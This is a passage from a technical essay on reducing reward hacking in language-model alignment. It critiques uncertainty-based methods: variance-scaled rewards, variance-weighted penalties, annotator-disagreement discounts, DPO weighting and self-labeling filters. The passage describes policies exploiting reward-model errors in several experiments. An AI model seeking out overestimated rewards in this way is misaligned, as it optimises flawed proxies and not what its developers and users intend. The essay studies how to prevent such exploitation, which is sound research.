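| Qwen2.5-7B | Divided by σ² | 7.0% | 5.8% | 4.7% |

Subtraction made almost no difference, perhaps because a factor of 0.1 is too weak. Division helped most when the policy could move far from the reference model, where it can most easily exploit errors in the reward model. The reward models were poor, averaging 58.6% accuracy on held-out pairs, so the policy had many errors to exploit.

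The size of the Qwen effect is uncertain. The paper reports 18 to 20 runs per figure in its text but 60 to 69 in one of its tables. Even with 20 runs, the gap at the loosest limit would be about 13 failures against 1, which would be hard to attribute to chance. At the tightest limit it would be about 5 against 1, which is much weaker evidence. Unlike the other two methods, the division method also centred its rewards by subtracting c. A run with centred rewards and no variances would show how much of the improvement came from uncertainty.

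The theory does not cover these runs, because its definition of a small update is far too strict for whole responses from a language model. It still helps explain when division can work. If every response has the same variance, division only changes the scale. The ensemble also has to be large enough to estimate the variances. In one simulation, the risk was 3.4% without division, 2.3% with variances from five ensemble members, and 5.2% with variances from three.

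Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply the penalty for moving away from the reference model by σ² instead of changing the reward. They trained 80 GPT-2 policies with this penalty and 80 with ordinary PPO, using the average score of a ten-head ensemble. Weighting the penalty this way reduced the risk of a bad run from 29% to 5%, but the mean reward was statistically the same (0.34 against 0.31).

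Their other experiments used a different kind of uncertainty, disagreement among people. They asked a language model to give each text a range of scores on behalf of a diverse population, with a wide range where people would disagree. The training reward was a random draw from that range, and the true reward was its midpoint. With Mistral-7B and ranges from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the variance-based penalty reduced the risk from 36% to 7%. But the variance causes errors here only because the policy trains on a random draw. Training on the midpoint would have removed the errors without any penalty.

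### Discounting for both uncertainties

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, lowers the value of an action for both reasons at once. An action's score is

μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)),

where μ is the average of several value estimates, σ_m is their standard deviation and σ_h is the standard deviation of ratings from three simulated annotators. The constants λ, α and β set the strength of the discount.

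Annotators can disagree widely even when the error in their average rating is small. If ratings have a standard deviation of 3, the average of three ratings has a standard error of 1.7, and the average of 300 has a standard error of 0.17. Singha's σ_h is about 3 in both cases, so collecting more ratings would not reduce the discount. A developer might still want to avoid actions that divide people, but that is a decision about whose preferences should count, not a correction for an unreliable reward.

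Like the multiplicative penalty in uncertainty-penalized DPO, the formula raises negative values. Singha's proof that the discount lowers the score covers only positive μ.

Singha tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid with a goal and three traps that give a misleading reward. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard learning algorithm visited the traps about 4,290 times and Singha's method visited them 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. The average reward fell from 166 to 1.2. Singha describes the low reward as intentional, because the standard algorithm earned most of its reward from the traps. However, reaching the goal earns 10, so an average of 1.2 suggests that the agent seldom got there. An agent that avoids most rewards will also avoid most traps, so this comparison can't show whether the method made the agent cautious or just inactive.

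### Why DPO blurs the distinction

With a separate reward model, a developer can give every human label full weight and penalize the reward for uncertainty later. Down-weighting the labels as well counts the same uncertainty twice. At full weight, the 8 honest Faroese labels give an average estimate of 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.58. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.09, so a cautious policy still moves slightly towards the correct verb. At a weight of 0.2, the estimate is 0.29 and the standard deviation is 0.85. The same subtraction gives −0.56, so the policy no longer moves towards the correct verb.

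DPO defines its implicit reward by how the policy's probabilities differ from the reference model's, so a single loss trains both the reward and the policy. Giving an uncertain pair a low weight therefore reduces the label's influence on the reward and also keeps the policy close to the reference model, though the developer may want only the second effect.

Changing a pair's β instead of its weight can still partly separate the two effects. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer one of two responses, and no other pair affects the margin between them. With enough labels and training, ordinary DPO settles at a margin of 1. Giving the pair a weight of 0.2 slows training but doesn't change the final margin. Raising β by 30% for that pair reduces the margin to 0.77 when measured with the original β, so training still fits the 73% preference rate but changes the policy less. The multiplicative penalty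 in uncertainty-penalized DPO has this effect.

Real training runs are short and pairs share parameters, so either change can leave the policy closer to the reference model. A developer could not tell from the trained policy alone whether it had learned the preference but moved only slightly toward it, or had never learned it.

### Labels that the reward model writes

Some training methods use the reward model to label new pairs of responses, as AERO does for prompts on which its ensemble agrees. The case for giving uncertain pairs less weight is much stronger for these pairs than for pairs labeled by people. A correct human label on the Faroese pair provides new evidence about the verb, but a label from the reward model would not, because anyone with the model could already calculate it.

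Uncertainty also predicts whether a label produced by the model is wrong. If the model's probabilities are accurate, its labels are wrong 2% of the time on pairs where it predicts 98%, and half the time on pairs where it predicts 50%. Training on a label from the second group as though a person had written it would treat a guess as a firm preference.

Formenti and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the benefit. Dropping the 10% of pairs with the highest variance would raise their ensemble's agreement with the oracle from 75.7% to 77.5%, and dropping the 10% with predictions closest to 50% would raise it to 78.3%. It makes sense that the second filter, which uses total uncertainty, works better, because a label the ensemble assigns to a near tie is no more useful than one it assigns to a pair its members disagree on.

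Filtering does not remove errors that every member of an ensemble shares, such as a bias towards longer responses, and training on the remaining labels will strengthen those errors. The labeler in AERO's experiments rejected almost a quarter of the ensemble's most confident labels. A developer who relies on a filter should have people check some of the labels it keeps, and repeat the check as the policy changes, since the reward model may be less accurate on the new policy's responses. The pairs the filter removes are good candidates for human labeling.

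### Responses with few comparisons

It is harder to tell whether less weight is justified when some responses in a fixed dataset appear in many comparisons and others in only a few. Suppose response A won both of its comparisons against a standard response, and response B won 70 of 100. Without a prior, the Bradley–Terry estimate of A's score is infinite, which seems to justify giving A's labels less weight.

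A prior already solves this problem. With a normal prior of precision 1, the estimated advantage over the standard response is 0.68 for A and 0.81 for B, so two lucky wins do not rank A above B. Also weighting A's labels by 0.2 would reduce its estimate to 0.18. If A is the better response, this weighting discards much of the evidence for it.

Caution is easier to justify when the policy has to choose between A and B and nobody can collect more labels. The estimates for A and B have standard deviations of 0.83 and 0.21. Subtracting one standard deviation from each estimate gives −0.16 for A and 0.60 for B, so a cautious policy would strongly favour B. This doesn't require changing the weight of any label. If more comparisons of A arrive later, the developer can update the estimate for A without first undoing a discount.

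The table below matches each situation to a suitable use of model uncertainty.

| Situation | Source of the label | Assumed error | Use of model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest annotation | People | Bradley–Terry randomness and random flips | Choosing which pairs to label, not lowering their weight |
| Targeted attack | People, with an adversary who can flip some labels | A few flips where leverage is high | Capping each label's influence, if the number of flips has a known limit and more labels can follow |
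| Policy optimization | None; a reward model scores new responses | Overestimated rewards that the policy seeks out | Making the policy respond less to uncertain rewards, after fitting the reward with full weights |
| DPO | People | Random labels, and a policy that acts too strongly on them | Limiting the policy's movement, for example through β, while keeping the label's weight |
| Self-labeling | The reward model | The reward model's own mistakes | Dropping uncertain pairs or sending them to people, with total uncertainty as the filter |
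| Few comparisons | People | Chance results in small samples | Caution when choosing responses, with a prior instead of lower weights during fitting |
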